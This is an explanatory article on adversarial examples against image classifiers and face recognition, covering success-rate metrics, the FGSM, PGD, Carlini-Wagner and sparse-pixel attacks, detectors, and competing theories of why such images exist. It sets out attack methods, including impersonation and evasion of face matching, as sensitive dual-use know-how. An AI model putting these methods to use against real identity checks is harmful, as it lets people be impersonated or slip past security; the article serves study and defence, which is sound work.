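# Adversarial examples against image classifiers and face recognition: attacks, defences, detection and what success rates show

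## What is an adversarial example, and how is an attack's success counted?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a machine learning model gets it wrong, although a person would still label it correctly. Usually the input is a photograph and the change is a faint pattern laid over it. The photograph looks the same to people, but an image classifier (a program that labels what a picture shows) gives it a different label. Since 2013, researchers have found such images for many types of image classifier and for face recognition systems, and have published many papers on how to compute them, train models to withstand them and detect them before they do harm.

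The standard illustration of an adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the original photograph to GoogLeNet, a classifier built at Google, which labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then moved the pixel values up or down by roughly the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, and GoogLeNet labelled the new image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The added pattern looks like coloured static. GoogLeNet labelled the pattern alone "nematode", with 8.2% confidence, so it did not contain a hidden gibbon in any ordinary sense.

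### The discovery

People were fooling machine learning systems before anyone tried it on photographs. Goodfellow's (2016) lecture slides for a Berkeley course start the timeline in 2004, with work on getting spam past a filter. The first attack on neural networks in that timeline comes from *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013. The paper's demonstration used a simple linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. An algorithm altered a 3 step by step, with the total change capped at 5,000 grey levels, which averages about 6 levels out of 255 for each of the image's 784 pixels. The classifier labelled the result a 7, though it only weakly resembled one.

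Their more practical test used malicious PDF files, which a linear classifier almost always missed once the attacker had added 5 to 10 keywords to each. Attackers who could not see the classifier, and who trained a copy of it on 100 sample files, did only slightly worse.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named "adversarial examples" and shifted their study to deep networks and photographs. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a nearly identical image that the network misclassified. In one demonstration, small changes to a set of randomly chosen photographs made a network label them all "ostrich".

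Whether a small change fools these networks depends on its direction as well as its size, and an attacker has to compute that direction. Szegedy and colleagues showed this by comparing computed changes with random noise on a small network that read handwritten digits. Computed changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel (on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1) reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors.

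### From pixels to a label

A digital photograph is a list of numbers. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and an ordinary 8-bit file stores each of them as a whole number from 0 to 255, which makes 256 levels. Researchers usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. A classifier is a function that takes this list, x, and returns one score for each class it knows. The raw scores, Z(x), go by the name of logits. A final step, the softmax, converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

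F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ)

The predicted label C(x) is the class with the highest probability, and "confidence" is that probability.

Suppose a toy classifier has three classes and gives a photograph the logits 2 for panda, 1 for gibbon and 0 for nematode. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, so the label is "panda". If a change to the pixels raises the gibbon logit to 2.5 and leaves the others unchanged, the probabilities become 35.9%, 59.2% and 4.9%, and the label changes to "gibbon".

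A loss function measures how wrong an output is, given the correct label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. In the toy case, the change raises the loss from 0.41 to 1.02. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss over many labelled images. It uses the gradient, a list of slopes for how fast the loss would rise or fall if each parameter changed slightly. An attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction to change each pixel value to increase the loss. Many attack algorithms search along this gradient.

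Most of the experiments use one of three collections of labelled images. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes such as truck and airplane. ImageNet is a much larger database of photographs, and classifiers commonly train on over a million of them in 1,000 categories. Image size matters for an attacker, who can change 784 numbers in an MNIST image, 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image and about 150,000 in a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels.

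### The size of a change

An attacker who may change an image without limit can replace the panda with a gibbon, which proves nothing. Tests therefore set a perturbation budget, ε, the largest change allowed, and state a distance in which to measure it. Three distances are common:

- L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ.
- L2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change: square the change to each value, add up the squares and take the root.
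- L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value.

A common budget for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255 in L∞ distance. The attacker may change all 3,072 values in the image at once, each by up to 8 levels in either direction, which is about 3% of the full range. For example, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128.

The choice of distance changes which images count as close. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255, the L∞ distance is 0.031 and the L2 distance is 1.74. If the attacker instead changes only one value, from 0 to 1, the L2 distance falls to 1 but the L∞ distance rises to 1, more than thirty times the 8/255 budget. None of the three distances measures what people notice. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of models that resist attack, treats resistance to small changes of this kind as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

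### What the attacker wants and knows

The budget is one part of a threat model, which is a test's stated assumptions. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Biggio and colleagues had already used much the same division in their work on PDF files.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model returns the wrong label that the attacker chose. *Can We Rely on AI?* (2023) describes a targeted attack that made a small ImageNet classifier label an image of a golden retriever as a "cabbage butterfly". The attack used stock demonstration software, and the only significant edit was to change the target from "great white shark" to "cabbage butterfly".

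Attacks are classed as white-box or black-box according to what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's full parameters and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the parameters, and Dong and colleagues separate three such settings. In the first, the attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and relies on transfer, meaning that the same images also fool the real model. In the second, the attacker sends images to the real model and reads its output probabilities. In the third, the attacker also queries the real model but sees only a label. Tests of the second and third settings normally cap the number of queries.

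If the model has a defence, a white-box attacker also knows how the defence works. An attack that uses this knowledge to target the defence is called an adaptive attack.

### Faces, embeddings and thresholds

Face recognition needs somewhat different terms, because a system has to handle people who were not in its training data and so cannot have a class for each of them. The network instead turns a photograph of a face into an embedding, a list of numbers (often several hundred) that represents the face. Training pushes embeddings of the same person together and embeddings of different people apart. To compare two photographs with embeddings a and b, many systems compute the cosine similarity

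cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. If the similarity reaches a match threshold T, the system declares a match.

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of the same person that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold T lowers the first rate and raises the second, so NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020), a report from the US standards agency, writes both as functions of T. Operators of identity checks tend to set T very high. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1* gives the default false match rate in the current NIST test as one in a million. At that setting, an algorithm ranked 112th on border photographs, in a test of more than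 350 algorithms overall, wrongly rejected 1.08% of same-person comparisons.

These figures apply to one-to-one verification, where someone claims an identity and the system compares the live photograph with a single stored one, as at a passport gate. In one-to-many identification, no identity is claimed and the system compares the photograph with everyone enrolled, so errors also depend on the size of the database. With a false match rate of one in a million and a million people enrolled, a stranger would falsely match at least one of them about 63% of the time, if the comparisons were independent. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) therefore writes its false positive identification rate as a function of the number enrolled and T. It also distinguishes identification, with T above zero, from investigation, with T at zero, where the system returns its best candidates however weak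 the matches are.

An attack on such a system moves an embedding across the threshold. In impersonation, the attacker's photograph becomes close enough to another chosen person's to match. In evasion, it becomes too far from the attacker's own stored photograph to match. The same altered photograph may succeed at one value of T and fail at a stricter one, so a success rate against face recognition means little unless the threshold is also reported.

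### Counting correct answers and successful attacks

For a classifier the count begins with clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that it classifies correctly. With N test images xᵢ and their correct labels yᵢ,

clean accuracy = (number of images with C(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / N

Robust accuracy is stricter. By its formal definition an image counts only if the model gives the correct label to every version of it within the budget:

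robust accuracy = (number of images with C(x′) = yᵢ for every x′ within distance ε of xᵢ) / N

Nobody can check every altered version of an image. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method stays feasible as the problem grows. Testers therefore run attacks and publish the share of images still classified correctly under the strongest attack they tried. A weak attack misses some errors, so this figure can be too high but never too low. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) notes that a high score alone does not show whether the defence is strong or the attack was weak.

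The figure also applies to only one value of ε. Scionis and colleagues prefer to plot robust accuracy as a curve over all values of ε, since the curves of two models can cross. When they changed ε from the usual reference value, 17 defences on CIFAR-10 moved at least five places in the L2 ranking.

Attack success rate looks like the mirror image of robust accuracy, but it often has a different denominator. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, count only images that the model got right before the attack:

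attack success rate = (images right before the attack and wrong after it) / (images right before the attack)

From this it follows that

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

An invented example shows how much the numbers can differ. Model A classifies 940 of 1,000 test images correctly before an attack and 750 after it. Under the same attack on the same images, Model B goes from 800 correct to 700.

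| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 940/1,000 = 94% | 800/1,000 = 80% |
| Robust accuracy | 750/1,000 = 75% | 700/1,000 = 70% |
| Error under attack | 250/1,000 = 25% | 300/1,000 = 30% |
| Attack success rate, images first classified correctly | 190/940 = 20.2% | 100/800 = 12.5% |
| Newly wrong images, as a share of all images | 190/1,000 = 19% | 100/1,000 = 10% |

A report could correctly give the attack's success rate on Model A as 25%, 20.2% or 19%. The 25% includes 60 images that the model got wrong without any attack. The identity above holds, since 94% × (1 − 0.202) is 75%.

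Model A gives more correct answers under attack than Model B, yet the attack has a higher success rate against Model A, because Model B already misclassified many of the difficult images without an attack. *RobustBlack* reports success rate so that a model's ordinary errors do not affect the assessment of its robustness, which is reasonable for comparing attacks. Robust accuracy is probably the better guide for someone choosing a model to use, since it counts all errors under attack, including those the model would have made anyway. Success rate and robust accuracy add up to 100% only when clean accuracy is 100%.

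The denominator also varies in other ways. Dong and colleagues measure untargeted success over the images that the model first classified correctly, but targeted success over all images. An image that the model already mistook for the target class can therefore count as a targeted success even if the attack had no effect.

Researchers also define a "wrong" label differently. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues list three definitions in use: the model gives the altered image a different label from the one it gave the original, a label that is incorrect for the altered image, or a label that is incorrect for the original. Suppose a model labels a picture of a cat "dog", and an alteration changes the label to "cat". The altered picture is an adversarial example under the first definition, even though its label is now correct, but not under the other two. The three definitions are nearly equivalent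 when the model is accurate and the alteration is too small to change what the picture shows.

### Counting with a detector

A detector is a component meant to recognise and reject adversarial inputs. It usually gives each image a suspicion score and rejects those above a cut-off. Its true positive rate is the share of adversarial images it rejects, and its false positive rate is the share of ordinary images it rejects by mistake. Both rates are needed to judge a detector. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, found that one pair of detectors could catch 70% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images only by also rejecting 40% of ordinary ones.

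Many papers summarise a detector by its AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the cut-off moves. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector can have a high AUC and still miss every attack when few false alarms are allowed. For example, a detector might give its highest scores to an unusual 5% of ordinary images, the next highest to all the adversarial images, and the lowest to the remaining ordinary images. Its AUC would be 0.95, but it would catch no attacks at any cut-off that rejects fewer than 5% of ordinary images.

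Results also depend on what the attacker knows about the detector, and Carlini and Wagner test against three attackers:

- The unaware attacker computes adversarial examples against the classifier alone and does not know that a detector exists.
- The attacker who knows the detector's type also knows how its makers trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data, and can train a substitute on similar data.
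- The fully informed attacker has the detector's parameters and searches for an image that fools classifier and detector together.

A detector that fails against the unaware attacker needs no further testing, because the other two attackers can use the same images. A detector that works against the fully informed attacker should also work against the two who know less.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) combines classifier and detector into one figure by multiplying the success rate over all images by the share of adversarial images that the detector misses. If a detector misses 30%, 57 of the 190 successful attacks on Model A get past it, or 5.7% of all images. This assumes that the detector misses these 190 at the same rate as the adversarial images its makers tested it on, but a fully informed attacker tries to make it miss more. The combined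 figure also leaves out the effect on ordinary users. With a false positive rate of 5%, the same detector would reject about 47 of the 940 unaltered images that Model A classifies correctly.

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) defines a system with a detector as robust on an image only if it meets two conditions. It must accept the unaltered image and label it correctly, and it must either reject or correctly label every altered version within the budget. Without the first condition, a detector that rejected everything would score 100%.

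## How is an adversarial image computed, and why does such an image exist?

An attacker with full access to a classifier can treat computing an adversarial image as one of two optimisation problems. The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent try to raise the classifier's loss as far as possible while keeping the change to the image within a fixed limit. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen label.

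### One step along the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and made the panda image with it. The method computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

where L is the loss, y is the correct label, and "sign" replaces each number in the gradient by +1 or −1. A computer runs the image through the model once and works backwards from the loss to the pixels once. It then moves every pixel value by the full ε, upwards if the loss rises with that value and downwards if it falls. For a targeted attack, the attacker puts the target label in place of y and subtracts the step, so that the loss for the target goes down.

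An L∞ limit applies to each pixel value separately, so changing one value less does not allow a larger change to another. FGSM therefore changes every value by the full amount allowed, even though some pixels matter more than others. If the loss were exactly linear in the pixel values, no other change within the limit would increase it more.

A linear model also shows why such small changes add up. Take a score that is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, with every weight equal to +0.01 or −0.01, and a budget of ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. If each value moves in the direction of its weight's sign, every value adds 0.01 × 0.031 to the score, and the total shift is

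3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel. The average shift is zero, and one standard deviation is

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

The two changes are the same size in both L∞ and L2 distance, but the aligned one changes the score about 55 times as much. Suppose the score is the gibbon logit minus the panda logit and starts at −0.5. The aligned change raises it to 0.46, which flips the label to "gibbon", while a typical random change leaves it between −0.52 and −0.48.

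The ratio between the two shifts is the square root of the number of inputs, so it grows with image size. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, it is about 388. This also explains why training on random noise is a poor defence. In Goodfellow and colleagues' tests, a small network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images, and 86.2% after training on images with random noise of the same size.

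Those tests used ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a visible change that leaves the digits readable. A linear classifier that separated 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on the original images and 99% on images altered by FGSM.

### Many steps within the budget

The gradient describes the loss only near the image where the attacker computed it. A deep network's loss curves, so a direction that raises it at first may stop doing so before the step reaches the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and computes a new gradient after each:

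xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which brings the image back inside the budget after each step. For an L∞ budget, projection means clipping each pixel value to within ε of its original value and to the range an image file allows. Suppose a pixel's original value is 120, the budget is 8 levels and the step is 2. If the attack begins at 117 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The next step would take it to 129, so projection returns it to 128.

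The attack begins at 117 in this example because PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget. A climb from one starting point may end on a local peak of the loss, so testers repeat it from several points and keep the best result. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images per dataset to see how much the starting point matters. The runs ended at many different peaks of very similar height. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD.

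*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* shows that iterating makes an attack stronger. Its CIFAR-10 model, trained to resist attack, classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. With ε = 8/255, accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. An evaluation that used only FGSM would therefore have overstated the model's robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points. Because PGD can also fail to find adversarial images, later evaluations combine several attacks, as in the AutoAttack ensemble.

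The gap between single-step and iterated attacks is much wider when the attack is targeted. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs with randomly chosen target labels and let each method use whatever ε it needed. The single step reached the target for 2% of the photographs, and an iterated version for 99%. For untargeted attacks, the single step succeeded every time. Many directions lead out of the correct class, but reaching one particular class out of a thousand usually requires changing direction as the gradient of the loss changes.

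### The smallest change that works

Carlini and Wagner's own attack has no fixed budget. For L2 distance, it looks for the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

The first term is the squared length of the change. The second is a penalty that stays positive until the model returns the target label t:

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The inner expression is a margin, the largest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. For the toy panda photograph, with gibbon as the target, the margin is 2 − 1 = 1. It falls to zero when gibbon's logit equals panda's. With κ = 0, the penalty stops falling at that point, so the optimiser can then reduce the total only by shrinking the change to the image.

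The confidence parameter κ sets how far the target's logit must lead the runner-up's before the penalty stops falling. A lead of 20 means the classifier rates the target nearly 500 million times as probable as the runner-up. A larger κ requires a larger change to the image, but the result is more likely to fool other models. In a test on two digit classifiers, each trained on half of the data, the share of adversarial images made for one that also fooled the other rose steadily as κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%.

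The constant c sets how much the penalty counts relative to the size of the change. If c is too small, the optimiser leaves the image almost unchanged and the penalty stays high. If c is too large, the penalty dominates and the optimiser reaches the target with a larger change than necessary. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while above 1 it always succeeded but with growing distortion. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c that works by repeatedly halving the interval in which it must lie. Their comparison of penalties used 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 optimisation steps in each, or up to 200,000 steps per image, whereas FGSM takes one.

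The choice of logits over probabilities also matters because the softmax is nearly flat when a model is very confident, so small changes to the pixels barely change the probabilities. For one penalty built on probabilities, the average gradient was about one millionth near the original image and about one half at the nearest adversarial example, so no single value of c suits both. The margin between logits changes at a much steadier rate from one image to the other.

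Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so the attack writes each new value as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies in that range, and optimises w freely. It then rounds the values to the 256 levels of an image file and, if rounding has undone the attack, adjusts single values until it works again. A related version for L∞ distance made the classifier assign the randomly chosen target class to every one of the 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The largest change to any pixel value in a photograph was 0.006 on average, or about 1.5 levels out of 255.

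### Changing only a few pixels

FGSM and PGD usually alter nearly every pixel slightly. A sparse attack, which has a budget in L0 distance, changes only a few pixels but may give them any value. Gradients are less helpful here because they are accurate only for small changes, and a pixel may jump from black to white. Carlini and Wagner dealt with this by running their L2 attack, freezing the pixel that contributed least, and repeating until the attack failed.

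A current method, from November 2026, separates what the gradient can do from what it cannot. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) introduces Gradient-guided Random Search, which starts with k randomly chosen pixels at random values and then repeats four operations:

1. It computes the gradient at the current image and scores each unchanged pixel by how much changing it should help, and each changed pixel by how much restoring it should hurt.
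2. It draws some pixels to add and an equal number to restore. The draw favours good scores but leaves room for others.
3. It sets each added pixel's colour channels to their minimum or maximum, according to the sign of the gradient.
4. It runs the new image through the model and keeps the swap only if the measured loss has improved. Otherwise it sets those pixels aside and tries others.

The last operation matters most. On nine CIFAR-10 models trained to resist attack, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of adding a pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28, and on ImageNet models it was around zero or negative. When the researchers let the search accept every swap, the share of test images that withstood the attack rose by 9 to 29 percentage points.

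The attack reduced an ordinary classifier to 0.1% robust accuracy by changing 10 of the 1,024 pixels in each CIFAR-10 image. On ImageNet, changing 50 of roughly 50,000 pixels reduced a standard network to 3.3%, and the most resistant of four specially trained networks to 26.4%. The usual test for this threat model combines three attacks and counts a success if any of them fools the classifier. The new attack beat that combination or came within one percentage point of it in 17 of 18 main settings, using less than half of the combination's maximum computation. It requires the model's gradients, so it does not replace attacks that rely on queries or transfer.

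### Are the models too linear?

Szegedy and colleagues first thought adversarial examples were rare pockets in the space of images, scattered among the correctly classified ones. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reports that they compared them to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every real number but which a random draw almost never hits. If this were right, an attacker would have to find precise points, and two separately trained models would be unlikely to share them.

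Goodfellow and colleagues found instead that a step in the right direction produces wrong labels over a wide range of step sizes. Their explanation is that networks are too linear. Designers choose components that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train, so the arithmetic of the 3,072-input example applies to them approximately. If this explanation is right, an attack that treats a deep network as linear, and so needs little computation, should work, and it does. Adversarial images should also transfer between models trained on the same task, because those models should end up with similar weights. On digits that both models misread, a linear classifier gave the same wrong answer as a deep network 84.6% of the time. A much less linear model, whose units respond only near particular points, agreed with the deep network 54.3% of the time.

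*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether linearity explains the FGSM attack. Many networks divide the space of images into regions and are exactly linear inside each one. If linearity explained the attack, an image and its FGSM version should lie in the same region. They lay in different regions, and the network was less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation.

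A network's output can have many small bends along a line and still be nearly straight overall. When Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from 1,000 images to their adversarial versions, the target class's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The network cannot be exactly linear, because FGSM would then be the strongest possible attack within an L∞ limit, and PGD could not improve on it. Linearity explains how small changes accumulate, but not why training leaves a network sensitive to those particular directions.

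### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial images exist because of the features in the data that classifiers learn. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning that the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each image. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. Ordinary training rewards accuracy alone, so it does not favour ears and tails over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well.

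Their main experiment tests whether adversarial changes contain such features:

1. They took each training image, say a picture of a cat, and picked another label, say "dog".
2. They added a small adversarial change that made an ordinary network classify the picture as a dog.
3. They stored the altered picture with the label "dog". To a person, the resulting training set looks wrongly labelled throughout.
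4. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled images.

If the changes were meaningless quirks of the first network, the new one should learn nothing useful and score about 10% on CIFAR-10's ten classes. The table gives the actual accuracy on unaltered test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
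| Altered images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new label fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The bottom row shows the harder test, in which every cat receives the same new label, so a network that learned to recognise cats by their visible shape would mislabel the cats in the test images. The trained network still scored 43.7%, so it must have learned from the faint changes. This is strong evidence that at least some adversarial changes carry real information about the classes.

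The account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, because networks trained on similar data should learn similar brittle features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered images and found that the designs that learned most from them were also most easily fooled by adversarial examples made using the original network.

In a companion experiment, whose result has held up less well, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that kept only the features used by an attack-resistant network. They reported that ordinary training on this set produced a fairly robust classifier. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment at ε = 8/255 and measured 2.0% robust accuracy, compared with 61.6% for a network trained directly on adversarial examples. They found that the filtered images still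 contained non-robust features.

Crawford and colleagues also separate adversarial examples that use non-robust features from those they call bugs, which exploit blind spots of one particular network. They test each adversarial image on four more networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points. If the outputs of these networks barely change, the image exploited a quirk of the attacked network. Bugs are also fragile. When the researchers built adversarial images not to transfer to other networks, random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes returned about 86% of them to their original label. Ordinary PGD images kept the attacker's label about 95% of the time.

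On ordinary networks, bugs made up a sizeable share of successful attacks at small budgets, but most attacks at larger budgets used non-robust features. So both views are partly right, and how much each explains depends on ε. Ilyas and colleagues had noted that their results leave room for other causes.

It is less clear what the non-robust features look like. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small pieces of meaningful features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than artefacts unrelated to the object. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are generally useful. It argues that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

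### Too little data, or too many dimensions

Two theoretical arguments do not depend on what the features are. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied a simple problem with two classes, each a round cloud of points in d dimensions. In one version, a learner needs only one labelled example to classify ordinary points well, but to withstand L∞ changes of a fixed size it needs a number of examples that grows roughly as √d, whatever the learning method.

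A classifier trained on few examples has small errors in all its weights. These errors mostly cancel on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can choose a change to the input that makes them add up. Training on more examples averages the errors out.

This account and that of Ilyas and colleagues lead to different predictions about a network trained in the ordinary way on unlimited data. In the two-cloud problem, the network would become robust because its weights would be correct. If the data contain non-robust features that really predict the label, the network would keep using them and stay vulnerable. The relabelling experiment favours the second prediction for ordinary training on photographs, because the features it isolated worked on new images and so were not accidents of a small sample. Too little data could still limit networks trained against attacks.

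*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) gives a geometric argument for why adversarial examples exist. It proves that if a classifier errs on a fixed share of a high-dimensional sphere's surface, a typical point lies within a distance on the order of 1/√d of an error, where d is the number of dimensions. For example, suppose a classifier errs on 1% of the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions. Even if the errors form a single round cap, the arrangement that keeps them furthest from other points, half of all points lie within about 0.10 of the cap. By comparison, two random points are about 1.41 apart.

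The theorem implies that small adversarial changes are unavoidable unless errors are extremely rare. But photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, and Ilyas and colleagues object that such arguments often don't match how networks behave in practice. Training on adversarial examples, for instance, greatly raises robust accuracy without changing the number of pixels. An attacker can combine many small changes in a high-dimensional image, but their effect depends on what the network has learned.

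### Features that share neurons

The newest proposal concerns how a network stores what it has learned. A layer with 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but a network may need to represent thousands of features. It can fit them in by giving them overlapping directions, an arrangement known as superposition. The cost is interference. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, of length 1, the network reads feature j as

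aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

On ordinary images few features are active at once, so the sum stays small. An attacker can activate many of them slightly, choosing each sign so that they all push the reading of feature j in the same direction. If 100 features each overlap with feature j by 0.05, activating each at strength 0.1 adds 0.5 to the reading. The small effects add up as in the linear example, with features in place of pixels.

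Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea on small artificial networks that had to represent evidence about many classes using fewer numbers than classes, so the features overlapped. They calculated the best attack in advance from these overlaps, and the changes that PGD found pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When they gave the network as many numbers as classes, the overlaps disappeared and 1,000 attack attempts produced no adversarial example. The rate at which attacks transferred between networks was 5% when their features had settled into unrelated arrangements, and 98% when patterns in the training data forced the arrangements to match.

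On real images the evidence is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 image classifiers with a bottleneck before the final layer, and checked whether the overlaps between classes predicted how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. The correlation was 0.89 with a bottleneck of 2 numbers and 0.16 with 10. A classifier with ten classes normally has at least ten numbers at that point, and attackers still fool it easily. Overlap between classes in the last layer is therefore probably not the main cause of vulnerability in ordinary CIFAR-10 models, though overlap between features in earlier layers could be. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

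Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause. In toy networks, they found that more superposition made a network easier to attack and that training on adversarial examples reduced superposition. For ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they could test only the second effect, and only indirectly. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few features, and it worked better on attack-resistant versions of ResNet18. They also found that PGD images activated about 351 features in the last stage, compared with 126 for unaltered images. Both results fit the theory, but neither rules out another cause that changes along with robustness. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cautions that the formula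 for such an attack does not by itself show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

The superposition and non-robust-feature accounts agree that patterns in the data shape what networks learn, and that similar data lead to similar weaknesses. They disagree about what makes a feature brittle. In Ilyas and colleagues' account, a feature is brittle because a small change to the pixels can reverse it. In Stevinson and colleagues' account, the same feature could be robust in a network where it has its own direction and brittle in one where it shares a direction with other features. An experiment to decide between them would reduce superposition in a full-sized classifier without changing its training images, then measure robust accuracy. Gorton and Lewis had no method for reducing superposition in this way.

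### Do the same changes sway people?

People might also respond slightly to adversarial changes if the changes contain real traces of the target class, but they should not respond at all if the changes only exploit how one network is built.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, used a group of networks to compute changes to images, then showed people the altered images for less than a tenth of a second and had them choose between two labels. People made more mistakes on these images than on control images with the same pattern added upside down, so the pattern did more than make the picture harder to see.

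Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit. They showed people two altered copies of one picture, only one of them altered towards a class such as "cat", and asked which looked more like a cat, whether or not the picture contained one. More often than chance, people picked the copy that the networks also rated as more cat-like, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255.

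The changes slightly biased people's answers in a forced choice, whereas they make a network change its label, often with high confidence. People would still label the images correctly, so the images remain adversarial examples. But the bias is hard to explain if the changes exploit only bugs in individual networks. It fits the proposal that some non-robust features are small pieces of meaningful ones.

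## How can a weak test make a defence look strong?

A weak attack misses adversarial examples that exist, so a measured attack success rate is only a lower bound on a model's vulnerability. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 test images correctly, and 600 of them have an adversarial version within the budget. Its true robust accuracy on these images is 40%, but if an attack finds only 100 of those versions, the measured figure will be 90%.

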